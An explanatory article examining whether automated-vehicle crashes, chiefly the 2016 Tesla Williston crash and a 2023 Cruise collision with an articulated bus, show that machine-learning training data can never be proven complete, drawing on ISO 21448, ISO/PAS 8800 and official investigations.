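# Automated-vehicle failures in rare conditions as evidence that training data are incomplete

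## What is the open-world argument about training data?

In an automated vehicle, software does part or all of the driving. Engineers write some of that software by hand, but other parts, especially those that recognise cars, cyclists and pedestrians, use machine learning. Developers fit a model to a large collection of recorded or simulated examples, called the training data. The model must then work in road conditions that never exactly match those examples.

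The open-world argument is that nobody can ever show a set of training data to be complete, because nobody can list every condition that occurs on real roads. A data set is complete if it contains adequate examples of every condition relevant to safety in the intended use. Commentators often cite crashes of automated vehicles in unusual conditions as proof that completeness can't be shown. Three cases recur: the death of a Tesla driver in Florida in 2016, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and the injury of a pedestrian dragged by a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco in 2023.

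### How a driving system works

A driving system works in stages, starting with sensors. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) describe the usual sensors in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*. Cameras are cheap and give dense information, but they work poorly in low light and bad weather. Radar measures distance and speed. Lidar measures distance precisely by day and night by timing the return of laser light, but it performs poorly in fog, heavy rain and heavy snow, and its measurements can be too sparse to pick out small objects. Ultrasonic sensors cover the few metres around the car and are used mostly for parking.

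Three stages of software follow. Perception turns the measurements into a description of the scene, such as a pedestrian at the kerb twenty metres ahead. Prediction forecasts how each object will move over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the vehicle's own path and speed, which a controller passes on to the steering and brakes. Errors in one stage carry over into the next, so the planner cannot brake for a person whom perception has missed.

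Developers differ in which of these stages they train on data and which they write by hand, and their choices have changed over time. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains that perception was the natural place for learning to enter because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. People seem to grasp such categories partly through rules and partly through examples, and the rules help only at the margins. For example, the rule that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall lets a programmer discard some false detections. Planning is easier to write as rules, such as stopping at a red light or keeping a safe distance, and a common arrangement has been learned perception inside a structure that programmers wrote.

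Machine learning has since spread to later stages of the driving system. In an end-to-end system, a model turns sensor data into a steering command or a path, with or without recognisable intermediate stages. Salay and colleagues advised against this design in 2017 because any internal structure that forms in training can change arbitrarily when developers retrain the model on slightly different data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as an engineering target that is now achievable. The choice of design affects how to interpret a crash. If a programmer wrote the planner, the vehicle can fail in an unforeseen situation because a rule is missing, and no amount of training data would have supplied that rule.

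### Who is driving, and where

Developers specify the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to function, called its operational design domain, rather than promising that it will work everywhere. According to the international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), these conditions can concern place, time and environment, as well as the vehicle itself, such as its speed or what its sensors can perceive. A simple example would be "motorways, in daylight, without snow". A narrow domain shortens the list of conditions that the training data must cover, but a vehicle can find itself outside its domain partway through a trip, for example if it starts to snow. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that somebody or something must keep the vehicle inside the domain, and that in a vehicle without a driver this job falls by default to the system.

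ISO 21448 also sorts systems into levels by how human and machine divide the work. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when something goes wrong. At level 4, the system does all of this itself within a limited domain, and at level 5 it does so without that limit. The vehicles in the well-known cases fall into three groups, according to who was supposed to catch the system's errors.

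| Kind of vehicle | Examples | Who watches the road | Deployed product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Tesla, 2016 | The driver, at all times | Yes |
| Test vehicle with a human operator | Uber, 2018 | An operator working for the developer | No |
| Driverless service | Cruise, Waymo | The system | Yes |

A gap in the training data means something different in each row. The maker of a driver-assistance system does not claim to cover every condition, because the driver is expected to handle the rest. Drivers do stop paying attention, and under ISO 21448 falling asleep is a form of misuse that developers must consider if they could reasonably foresee it. A company that puts an operator in a test vehicle expects the system to fail sometimes, and finding gaps is much of the purpose of testing. Only the operator of a driverless service has released a vehicle on the understanding that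 it can handle its whole domain or come to a safe stop, so a missing condition contradicts what the developer had in effect claimed.

### The premises

The open-world argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A learned driving system is safe only if its training data contain adequate examples of every condition relevant to safety in its intended use.
2. Nobody can list the conditions on real roads in full.
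3. A test can check only conditions that somebody has listed.
4. Therefore nobody can demonstrate that the training data are complete, nor, given premise 1, that the system is safe.

Completeness drops out of reach by premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 supplies the reason to care.

That first premise comes from the role of data in a learned component. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, assumes that engineers fully specify what each component must do and then verify each refinement against the specification. A safety engineer can then trace any behaviour back to a requirement, and the requirement to a hazard. In a learned component, training examples replace the specification. Salay and colleagues call such a set of examples "necessarily incomplete" because it is a subset of the inputs the vehicle could receive, with no guarantee that the subset is even representative.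 Even a representative set of ordinary driving data will contain few dangerous situations, because they are rarer than harmless ones.

Premise 1 is too strong, though, as a strict condition for safety. Models often handle things absent from their training data, which is the purpose of learning from examples, and a vehicle can survive a perception error. For high-stakes safety components, Salay and colleagues recommend that developers run several pedestrian recognisers built on different models and data and treat disagreement as a warning, or confine the learned part to actions already known to be safe. They recommend these measures because they doubt that more or better training data alone could ever bring the error rate low enough. Incomplete data therefore remove one possible ground for calling a vehicle safe, but do not by themselves make it unsafe.

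*On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019), written by engineers at the car supplier Bosch, makes the fullest case for premise 2. It defines an "open context" as a setting with infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, so that no formal description can capture it completely. Public roads are its main example. An open context also changes, so features that did not exist when developers released a system can appear afterwards. Which conditions are relevant also depends on the machine. Metal structures beside the road may matter a great deal to a vehicle that relies on radar, while heat radiation is irrelevant until someone fits a sensor that reacts to it. A list of conditions drawn up for one vehicle may therefore be wrong for another with different sensors, and a data set that was adequate for the first may be incomplete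 for the second.

Poddey and colleagues also describe how conditions get lost during development. Developers simplify in steps, turning a product idea into a list of requirements, the requirements into a design, and the design into code. Each step uses only the output of the step before. If the requirements omit a condition, no later refinement will restore it, however careful the engineers are. They can recover it only by returning to the step where it was lost.

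Premise 3 follows from the same reasoning. Testers usually derive their tests from the simplified model of the road that the designers used. If that model omits a condition, the tests omit it too, and the system passes. Poddey and colleagues call the result a "misleading argument" and consider it worse than no evidence, because the passed test appears to support a false belief.

Taken literally, however, premise 3 is false. A car that drives on public roads for long enough meets conditions that nobody listed, and a tester can count how often it fails. Suppose that each mile independently has probability *p* of presenting a condition the system cannot handle. The chance of meeting none in *n* miles is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or approximately e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. If a fleet drove 100 million miles without such a failure, its testers could therefore claim, with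 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about three per 100 million miles. More miles without a failure would lower this bound but never bring it to zero. The calculation also assumes that the road and the software stay fixed, but the open context changes and developers retrain the model.

A better version of premise 3 would be that a test either checks listed conditions or samples the road, and that a sample can put an upper bound on how often unlisted conditions cause failures but can't show that none remain. The conclusion about completeness would still follow, but the conclusion about safety would have to change, because most people use "safe" to mean that the failure rate is low enough.

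Abbaspour and colleagues describe the industry's "data flywheel", a loop in which a company flags its vehicles' errors on the road, relabels the examples, retrains the model and releases the new version. They report that Tesla had gathered over nine billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026 and was aiming for ten billion as a threshold for safe unsupervised driving. A mileage target does not measure how many different conditions those miles include.

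Poddey and colleagues replace the goal of a perfectly valid system, which would carry no risk, with that of a system that carries no unreasonable risk. They do not conclude that automated driving is impossible. They propose that developers write down the assumptions behind the design and build monitors that report when one of them fails, and that this checking continue for as long as the vehicle is in use. Some errors will escape the monitors. In the worst class they describe, the first sign of trouble is a serious loss that the developers' existing models cannot explain.

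### What the standards ask for

Two ISO standards apply these ideas to engineering. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448, on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system's sensors, learned model or specification are inadequate for the situation. ISO distinguishes gaps in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, from limits of performance, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either may have no effect until a "triggering condition" occurs. In one of the standard's examples, a car on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. When a vehicle fails to detect an object, the triggering condition includes the object and whatever else kept the system from detecting it. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives bad weather and an unusual appearance as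 examples of such factors.

ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A scenario is hazardous if it causes the vehicle to behave dangerously. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the aim as making the class of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Developers evaluate the risk explicitly and reduce it | The vehicle copes, and developers know it |
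| **Unknown** | Developers use statistical testing to argue that the remaining risk is low enough | The vehicle would cope, but nobody has checked |

"Known" describes what the developers know at a particular time, so a scenario can change class even if the car and the road stay the same. The number of scenarios is also a poor measure of danger. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that risk depends on how likely each scenario is and how badly it could end, so a thousand very rare scenarios may matter less than one common one. ISO 21448 therefore calls for an argument that the remaining risk is sufficiently low. It does not require developers to eliminate every unknown hazardous scenario, so a company can fully comply with the standard while accepting every premise about open contexts.

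The newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), covers data in more detail. Its introduction states that applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project must instead build its own assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that the learned parts are safe enough. Researchers had been working on such cases for some years. For example, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) proposed four categories of evidence and a way to combine them.

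ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a life cycle for data sets, from safety analysis and requirements through design, collection and checking to maintenance after release. Abbaspour and colleagues list the properties it names: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Data lack independence, for example, when neighbouring frames of the same video end up in both the training and the test data, so that the model is tested on images very similar to those it was trained on. Completeness, in their paraphrase, means that the data cover the defined input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data. A data set with no night-time images is incomplete if the vehicle is supposed to drive at night.

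Developers can check whether a data set covers a defined input space, because they wrote the definition, and Salay and colleagues had already suggested coverage as a practical stand-in for completeness. But a data set may pass that check and still lack a condition that exists on the road, because the definition omits it. The open-world argument concerns these omitted conditions. Calling a company's data "complete" or "incomplete" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies whether the comparison is with the definition or with the road.

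Even the weaker check depends partly on judgement. *The missing link* (2021) quotes a data requirement from earlier safety cases that calls for a "sufficient range of environmental factors" within the operational design domain but gives no figure for what is sufficient. Engineers are supposed to derive such figures by translating the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this translation exists, although nobody has yet produced it for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may hand control back to a person.

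### Three claims that one crash supports unequally

People who cite a crash against training data tend to slide between three statements:

- This data set was incomplete.
- Every data set is incomplete.
- Nobody can ever prove a data set complete.

A training data set is incomplete if it lacks adequate examples of at least one relevant condition. A single crash can establish this, but only if the vehicle failed because those examples were missing and not for some other reason, which is hard to show. The finding also applies only to the data set used at the time. Once developers add the missing examples, they have a new data set, and the old crash does not show whether the new one is complete.

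A crash can support the claim that every training data set is incomplete, but no number of crashes can prove it. The strength of the support depends on how varied the evidence is. Ten failures from one company's data in one city are weaker evidence than ten from different companies, sensors and climates. The claim may also be false in very limited settings. For example, a shuttle that follows a fixed loop inside a closed hall might well have complete training data. On the open road, a counterexample would be hard to recognise, because one would first have to show that the data set was complete.

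If premises 2 and 3 hold in the repaired form, nobody can prove that a training data set is complete, and this would be true even if no automated vehicle had ever hit anything. It doesn't follow that every data set is incomplete, because a company might, by luck, have covered everything relevant and be unable to show it. But if every data set is incomplete, it does follow that nobody can prove one complete, since nobody can soundly prove a false claim.

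A crash is only indirect evidence about whether training data can be proved complete. For example, developers may have accepted a certain coverage score or number of test miles as proof of completeness. If a crash then exposes a gap in the data, an incomplete data set has met that threshold, so their method can no longer serve as proof. The crash does not show that other methods would fail.

The other route is through premise 2, and it depends on whether anyone had listed the missing condition. If nobody had thought of it (an unforeseen gap), the crash is evidence that competent people write incomplete lists. If the developers knew of the condition but left it out of scope (a known gap), the crash still shows that the data were incomplete, but it doesn't support the claim that the conditions cannot be listed, because the developers had already identified this one. If the sensors never registered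 the obstacle, or a hand-written planner disregarded an obstacle that the perception system had correctly detected, the crash is not evidence for any of the three statements.

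## How can one tell whether a crash came from missing training data?

Published accounts of a crash seldom settle whether the vehicle failed because training examples were missing. They usually cover what the vehicle detected and what it did, and the reader has to work back from there to the cause. Six questions, taken in order, help to do this:

1. Did the sensors register the hazard?
2. Which stage of the driving system went wrong, and did the developers train it on data or write it by hand?
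3. Was the condition in the training data or on the developers' list of tests?
4. Did the developers know of the condition before the crash?
5. Would added examples, with nothing else changed, have prevented the harm?
6. Would a simple rule that needs no recognition of the condition have prevented it?

The first step is to check whether the sensors registered the hazard, because training cannot supply information that never reached the software. A sensor registered the hazard if its raw measurements contained enough information to distinguish it, even if the software then misread them. If a person can make out a pedestrian in the recorded camera image, for instance, the camera registered the pedestrian.

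Identifying the stage that failed narrows the possible causes but doesn't show that training data were missing. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an analysis of test reports in which most disengagements, the moments when automated driving is interrupted, involved learned perception or decision systems. But a learned system can fail even when no training examples are missing, because the model is too small, the labels are wrong, or an engineer set the threshold for reacting too high.

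Whether the training data contained a condition depends on how the condition is described. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) describes a Google test car that came across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, and argues that no plausible simulation could have included this. That exact scene was probably in no developer's training data, though a slow-moving person in the road was probably in every developer's. Any crash is unprecedented if it is described in enough detail, so the description should include only the features that led to the error. The duck, for example, should be left out if the car would have behaved the same way without it.

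One can establish what the developers knew from internal documents, the limits they set on where the vehicle could drive, earlier incidents and warnings from outsiders. One engineer's knowledge counts if that engineer reported it and the company did nothing.

The question about added examples is the most important of the six and the hardest to answer. "Nothing else changed" means the same sensors, the same type of model and the same hand-written rules. Only the developer can retrain the model and replay the recorded scene. The added examples must also be ones the developer could have collected before the crash. Almost any learned model will do better on a particular crash after training on a recording of it, so that improvement shows very little about what was missing earlier.

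The last question tests the premise that a learned system needs complete data to be safe. Suppose a car must stay stopped after any collision until a person has checked the scene. The car can follow this rule without recognising what it hit. If the rule would have prevented an injury, the car could have been safe in that situation with incomplete data. The rule must also be tolerable in ordinary traffic, since forbidding the car to move at all would also have prevented the injury.

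### From the answers to five causes

| Cause | Answers that point to it |
|---|---|
| Unforeseen gap | The sensors registered the hazard, the data and tests lacked the condition, and nobody had listed it |
| Known gap | The data and tests lacked the condition, and the developers knew of it but left it out of scope |
| Design fault | The system had the information it needed, but its logic or structure did not use it |
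| Sensor limit | The measurements did not contain the information needed, whatever the training |
| Supervision failure | A driver, operator or company had the duty and a realistic chance to catch the error, and did not |

None of the six questions covers supervision directly, because a supervision failure occurs in addition to some other error. Identifying one requires checking who was meant to be watching and whether that person or organisation had time to act. Without the "realistic chance" condition, every crash would count as a supervision failure, since some company always approved the software.

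A single crash can have several causes. Suppose a hand-written planner drove through barriers that perception had correctly detected, because nobody had anticipated that kind of roadworks. The causes are the failure to anticipate the roadworks and a design fault, but not missing training data, because the planner was not trained on data. A data set may also lack a condition that was present at a crash but played no part in it. A gap in the data helps to explain the harm only if filling it would have prevented or reduced that harm.

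### A worked example: the Cruise car and the bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph, injuring nobody. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then filed a software recall for 300 vehicles with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. A software recall reports a safety defect that the company fixes by changing the software. The filing (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, 2023) and Cruise's blog post *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* describe the same sequence. The bus pulled out from a stop in front of the car, which at first detected both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software kept predicting that the hidden front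 section was moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

The sensors appear to have registered the hazard. The car hit the rear section, which was in plain view. Cruise explained that the car had reacted to the predicted motion of the front section rather than the actual motion of the rear. The sensors could not detect the front section, but the car did not need to detect it to stop.

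The error arose in prediction, but it is less clear whether Cruise had trained the component responsible. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that machine learning predicted a pedestrian's path in a later Cruise crash. A similar model may have predicted the path of the bus. But an engineer could also have written the assumption that a rear section follows the front, and Cruise did not disclose whether it was learned or written by hand.

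Cruise wrote that its vehicles encountered buses like this one every day, and that the car had recognised that this bus could bend. Articulated buses were therefore almost certainly in the training data, but the exact sequence of events may not have been. According to the filing, the problem occurred only when the car first saw both sections of the bus, the rear section then completely hid the front, and the bus slowed down close to the car within a few seconds. Cruise did not state whether its data or tests included this combination. If its tests did include it, they failed to expose the fault before release.

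There is no sign that Cruise knew of the problem in advance. It called the collision anomalous and reported no others with the same cause. It also described the problem as exceptionally rare, citing more than 1 million driverless miles. But Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January 2023, only ten weeks before the crash, and it did not say how many of those miles were driven on the new software. Miles driven on earlier versions cannot show how often the faulty one would cause a collision.

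The release date also bears on whether more examples would have helped. Cruise probably didn't lose its recordings of buses in January, and more plausibly changed how the software used information it already had. However, a release can include a retrained model, and retraining can alter behaviour in unintended ways. In that case, examples of buses braking while their front sections were hidden might have corrected the forecast, but they would have made no difference if the link between the sections was hand-written. Cruise released a fix within two days and described it only as a software update, which is compatible with either explanation.

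The car would probably have avoided the collision, or hit the bus less hard, if it had braked according to the measured distance and speed of the nearest object ahead, whatever that object was. This simple rule does not require the car to know that buses can bend. The car might even have done better if it had mistaken the rear section for an ordinary bus, because it would then have had no hidden front section to follow.

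The drawback of such a rule is that sensors sometimes detect objects that aren't there. A car that acts on every measurement will brake for some of them, and the driver behind may not stop in time. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by the engineer Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, mentions a May 2022 letter in which the agency told Tesla it had received 758 complaints of unexplained braking in two of the company's models. Developers therefore have a reason to let predictions override measurements at times. In this crash, the prediction overrode a good measurement of a large object directly ahead.

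The most likely cause is a design fault. The tests, and perhaps the training data, may also have lacked this sequence of events because no one foresaw it, but no published evidence establishes that it was missing from the training data. The evidence does not fit a sensor limit or a known gap, and nothing indicates that a person ignored a warning. Although the condition was rare, the crash is weak evidence that the training data were incomplete.

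Cummings gives a different account. She writes that Cruise blamed a model that estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus, and that the model rejected lidar data that had correctly detected the bus. She treats the crash as a lesson about "model drift", in which the relationship between a model's inputs and the right outputs changes over time. Her example is a fleet that moves to a city with different buses. If her account is right, missing or outdated training examples could well be part of the cause.

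According to Cruise's own documents, the car had identified the bus as articulated, which contradicts that version on its central point. These documents are more detailed and closer to the vehicle's records, but they don't independently confirm each other because both come from the company. Drift is an unlikely explanation because the cars encountered such buses daily. A sensor limit is also unlikely, since the sensors had detected the bus in both versions.

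### How published schemes sort the same failures

In ISO 21448, a functional insufficiency is a weakness that a triggering condition exposes. *STEAM & MoSAFE* explains that the weakness may lie in one element of the system, whose dangerously wrong output then contributes to hazardous behaviour by the whole vehicle. In the bus collision, the triggering condition was the bus going out of view and then slowing, the wrong output was the prediction element's forecast, and the hazardous behaviour was late braking.

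However, even when analysts correctly apply the standard's division of these weaknesses into specification and performance, it does not show whether missing data caused the failure. Specification weaknesses can include unforeseen gaps, known gaps and some design faults. Performance weaknesses include sensor limits and limited computing power, the latter an example from *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024). They also include an object detector's low detection rate, which could result from too few training examples, a poor model or a bad threshold.

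*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) also finds that ISO 21448's definitions are circular. The natural explanation for hazardous behaviour is that a triggering condition activated a functional insufficiency, but the standard defines both of those terms by their contribution to hazardous behaviour. The labels can't establish the cause by themselves, though they are still useful for describing a chain of events if the analyst has some other way of deciding which behaviour was hazardous.

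Cummings has proposed a taxonomy for AI hazard analysis. In her article for IEEE Spectrum, she groups real incidents under five broader lessons about coding errors, unpredictable failures, poor judgement under uncertainty, model maintenance and effects on the wider transport system. The same crash can appear more than once, as with the bus collision, which she cites as a case of both faulty software and inadequate maintenance.

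Cummings also discusses a June 2022 Cruise crash under both coding errors and judgement. The car was turning left when it predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius would turn too, and it stopped in the middle of the junction. The Prius went straight on and hit it, injuring passengers in both cars. Cummings notes that the Prius was moving too fast to make the predicted turn. She presents this and other incidents as evidence that neural networks struggle when the world does not match their training data. But oncoming cars often drive straight ahead, and checking the Prius's speed against the sharpness of the turn would have ruled out the prediction without any new training examples. On the facts she gives, a design fault explains the crash better than missing data.

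Other schemes classify causes outside the vehicle or incidents outside driving. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) reanalysed public investigation reports on Uber's fatal 2018 crash and identified five domains of risk, including structural and organisational ones. These domains separate causes that the label "supervision failure" groups together. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) assigns technical causes to incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection covering many kinds of AI system.

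### What each kind of source can establish

Official crash investigations are usually the best evidence. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes independently of the companies involved. It can combine vehicle records with interviews and company documents to help answer the questions about sensors, stages and prior knowledge, but it often needs the developer's help to interpret proprietary data. The NTSB identifies a probable cause and contributing factors to prevent further crashes, and it may do that well without examining the training set.

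A manufacturer writes its own recall filing as a formal statement to a regulator. The filing is good evidence of what the company admits and which software versions it considers defective, but it may be much weaker evidence of why the defect arose. In the bus case, the report published by NHTSA lists both the cause and the component involved only as "NR", for "not reported". Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the version the company submitted, names its director of communications as the company's representative. This is no reason to reject the account, but the document is not an independent engineering investigation, and the statement that the problem would not recur is also the company's own finding.

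Company blog posts add detail and sometimes a more favourable tone. Cruise described the damage to its car as minor, while Claims Journal (2023), an insurance trade news outlet, called it moderate. This difference does not affect the analysis of the bus collision, but Cruise's words "rare" and "unique" deserve more caution because they influence whether a reader sees an unforeseeable event or a software mistake.

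Reports by outside consultants can contain far more technical detail than recall filings, but the company may choose the scope and pay for the report. Koopman examined the two-part report that Cruise commissioned after its pedestrian crash of October 2023. Its writers interviewed available employees and contractors but no outsiders, and they excluded safety engineering practices from their scope. Parts of the technical analysis are redacted. Koopman recommends assuming that both parts present the company as favourably as possible. The passages that count against Cruise are therefore more persuasive than those that excuse it.

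None of these sources normally includes the training data, which companies almost never publish. *Mutual Benefit* proposes that companies testing automated vehicles on public streets be required to share safety data. Without access to the data, outsiders have to infer what a training set contained from indirect signs, such as how often the fleet encountered the condition, whether the software had a category for the object, and whether earlier versions handled it.

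The repair can also be informative, if the company describes it. If developers add training examples, change nothing else, and find that the vehicle now handles the condition in varied tests, they have good evidence that the earlier data were inadequate. A repair to hand-written code is harder to interpret, because it shows that the developers could remove the fault without new data, but new data might also have removed it.

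## Did the 2016 Tesla mistake a white trailer for the sky?

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a truck trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Investigators found that the car did not brake because nobody had designed it to brake for vehicles crossing its path. This is a more basic reason than the common explanation that the car's camera mistook the white trailer for bright sky. That explanation may be true, but no published evidence confirms it.

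The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which holds a set speed, keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead and steers within the lane. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), he was heading east at 74 mph on US-27A, a divided four-lane highway with a 65 mph limit. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes towards a side road. The car hit the right side of the trailer and passed under it, which tore off the car's roof.

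The truck driver should have given way. But the NTSB calculated from the slope of the road and the car's speed that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react, enough for either to prevent the crash. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), which closed the regulator's own investigation, estimates that the Tesla driver could have seen the trailer for at least seven seconds. He did not brake or steer. The car's collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched on, but neither activated, and the car's records show no sign that it detected the truck.

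### Where the bright-sky account came from

Tesla first described the crash publicly on 30 June 2016. The company wrote that Autopilot and the driver had both missed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky" (quoted in The Next Web, 2016). This wording implies that poor contrast was to blame but does not explain how the car's sensors or software failed.

News reports turned it into a specific camera error. WRAL TechWire wrote that the car's cameras had failed to distinguish the trailer from the sky, and DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) attributed the same claim to Tesla's website. The machine-learning researchers Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal then opened *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), a paper on vision models that estimate their own uncertainty, with a fatal crash in which a perception system confused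 the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They suggested that the system might have avoided disaster if it had detected its own uncertainty.

Tesla's own explanation was less settled. Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot's automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye's system* reprints a second statement in which the company blamed the trailer's high, white side and a radar signal that resembled an overhead sign. Four weeks after the first statement, Tesla staff told US Senate aides that they were still considering two theories, according to a Reuters source familiar with the meeting, cited in Fortune's *Tesla Is Mulling Over a Pair of Theories to Explain Autopilot Crash* (2016). Either the camera and radar had both failed to detect the trailer, or the radar had detected it and the system had dismissed it as a structure such as a bridge, in which case the colour of the sky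 does not fully explain the failure.

The official findings do not attribute the crash to the sky. A witness who had been driving west behind the truck, and so was facing the May afternoon sun, told investigators that glare was not a problem. According to the NTSB, the sun was high and behind the Tesla, so glare in its camera is unlikely. However, a white surface can blend into a pale sky without glare, and the witness's statement does not rule that out. Camera images of the trailer could have settled the question, but the images that investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event.

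The NTSB concluded that the car's control system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". This conclusion holds whether or not the trailer stood out against the sky.

### What the camera and radar were built to detect

The car's automatic emergency braking combined one forward-facing camera with one radar. Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip classified objects in the camera's images. NHTSA reports that the chip relied on a large set of images of the rears of vehicles. The images showed rears because the system was designed to prevent rear-end collisions. In a footnote, the agency adds that the side of a tractor-trailer would not be a "true" target in the chip's data set.

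The radar had a similar limitation, though it did not come from images. NHTSA explains that engineers had designed it for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. Automotive radar measures how fast an object is moving towards or away from the sensor. A truck crossing at a right angle has almost no speed of its own in that direction, so its radar signal resembles that of a stationary object. The "tune out" design that Tesla described to the Senate aides was meant to keep the car from braking dangerously for every bridge and sign it passed under.

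The car would brake automatically only if both sensors agreed. This requirement reduces false alarms, but it also means the car won't brake automatically if either sensor misses an obstacle.

The car did not strictly need to recognise a trailer from the side to brake for it, which complicates the explanation. In addition to braking for objects recognised as vehicles, the car had a second function, according to the NTSB. When the cruise control was on, this function could brake for an object that the camera had detected but could not classify, as long as the radar detected it too. Tesla told Electrek that the function dated from January 2016 and responded to any interruption of the "ground plane", meaning the road surface ahead.

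Why this function also failed is unknown. The radar may have treated the trailer as a sign, as Tesla suggested. The camera may also have missed it, because the trailer was high enough for the car's bonnet to pass under it and may have left some of the road visible. In either case, the lack of side views in the image set is only part of the explanation.

### Would side views of trailers have been enough?

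If Mobileye had added thousands of images of trailers seen from the side to its training data, and Tesla had changed nothing else, the camera might have recognised the trailer, but the car would still have needed radar confirmation before braking. If the radar confirmed only one crossing truck in ten, the car could brake for at most one in ten, however good the camera became. To fix this, engineers would have had to change how the system used the radar or let the camera trigger the brakes alone, and either change could have caused more false braking.

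Kendall and Gal's proposal has the same problem. A high uncertainty estimate from the camera would not have stopped this car, because the braking logic required both sensors to detect the trailer. Uncertainty estimates help only if engineers also specify how the car should respond to them.

The car would also have needed to predict where the truck was going. A vehicle crossing the road several seconds ahead has usually cleared it by the time the car arrives, so a car that braked for every such vehicle would be a hazard on any road with junctions. A system can learn to recognise trailers from images of them, but not to predict whether a particular trailer will still be in the way.

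The Tesla at Williston probably had enough time to stop. Its cruise control could brake at up to 0.5 *g*, half the acceleration due to gravity. At that rate, a car travelling at 74 mph (33 metres per second) needs *v*²/2*a*, or about 112 metres, to stop. It would have had to start braking when it was about 3.4 seconds from the trailer at that speed, and the trailer was visible for at least twice that long. A system that recognised the trailer promptly and judged its path correctly could have stopped the car.

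NHTSA describes agreement between the sensors as a condition for automatic braking, but does not state that a warning to the driver also required it. If the camera alone could trigger a warning, training it on side views might at least have alerted him. Only Tesla or Mobileye could have tested this.

### Engineers had already tested for this

The industry had known about the problem for years. In 2007, a partnership of carmakers began an NHTSA-sponsored project to develop tests for automatic braking. Its final report, published in 2011 and quoted at length by NHTSA, found that systems using radar, cameras or both worked against rear-end collisions. The project had also built tests in which a target vehicle crossed straight ahead of the car or turned left across its path, but no configuration of the systems could respond to these reliably. In one crossing test, the engineers noted that the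 systems usually recognised a target "very late or not at all prior to impact".

According to the 2011 report, crossing vehicles were left out because the events before such crashes were hard to predict and making the systems more sensitive could cause them to brake when they should not. The engineers did not expect carmakers to offer the function soon and suggested that other technologies might suit the problem better.

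NHTSA checked whether this had changed by the time of the Williston crash. It surveyed a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers, and none had designed automatic braking to respond to crossing vehicles in any car up to the 2016 model year. The agency also tested a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track. Both avoided most of the rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively when an artificial vehicle crossed or turned across its path.

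Mobileye gave the same explanation within days of Tesla's first statement. Its spokesman, Dan Galves, told Electrek that current automatic braking was designed for rear-end collisions, not for vehicles crossing from the side. Mobileye planned to close part of this gap by offering detection of vehicles turning across the car's path from 2018.

Mobileye had a commercial reason to direct attention away from its chip, and its relationship with Tesla soon broke down. In September, Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, told Reuters that the company had ended the partnership because Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety", as Fortune (2016) reported. He also said Autopilot was not designed to handle every possible crash situation safely. But Mobileye's account of automatic braking matches the 2011 tests and NHTSA's survey, neither of which depended on Mobileye's word alone. Tesla seems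 to have accepted the general point too. According to Global News' *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in fatal self-driving crash*, a person familiar with the Senate briefing said the company had called cross traffic a continuing challenge for automated driving.

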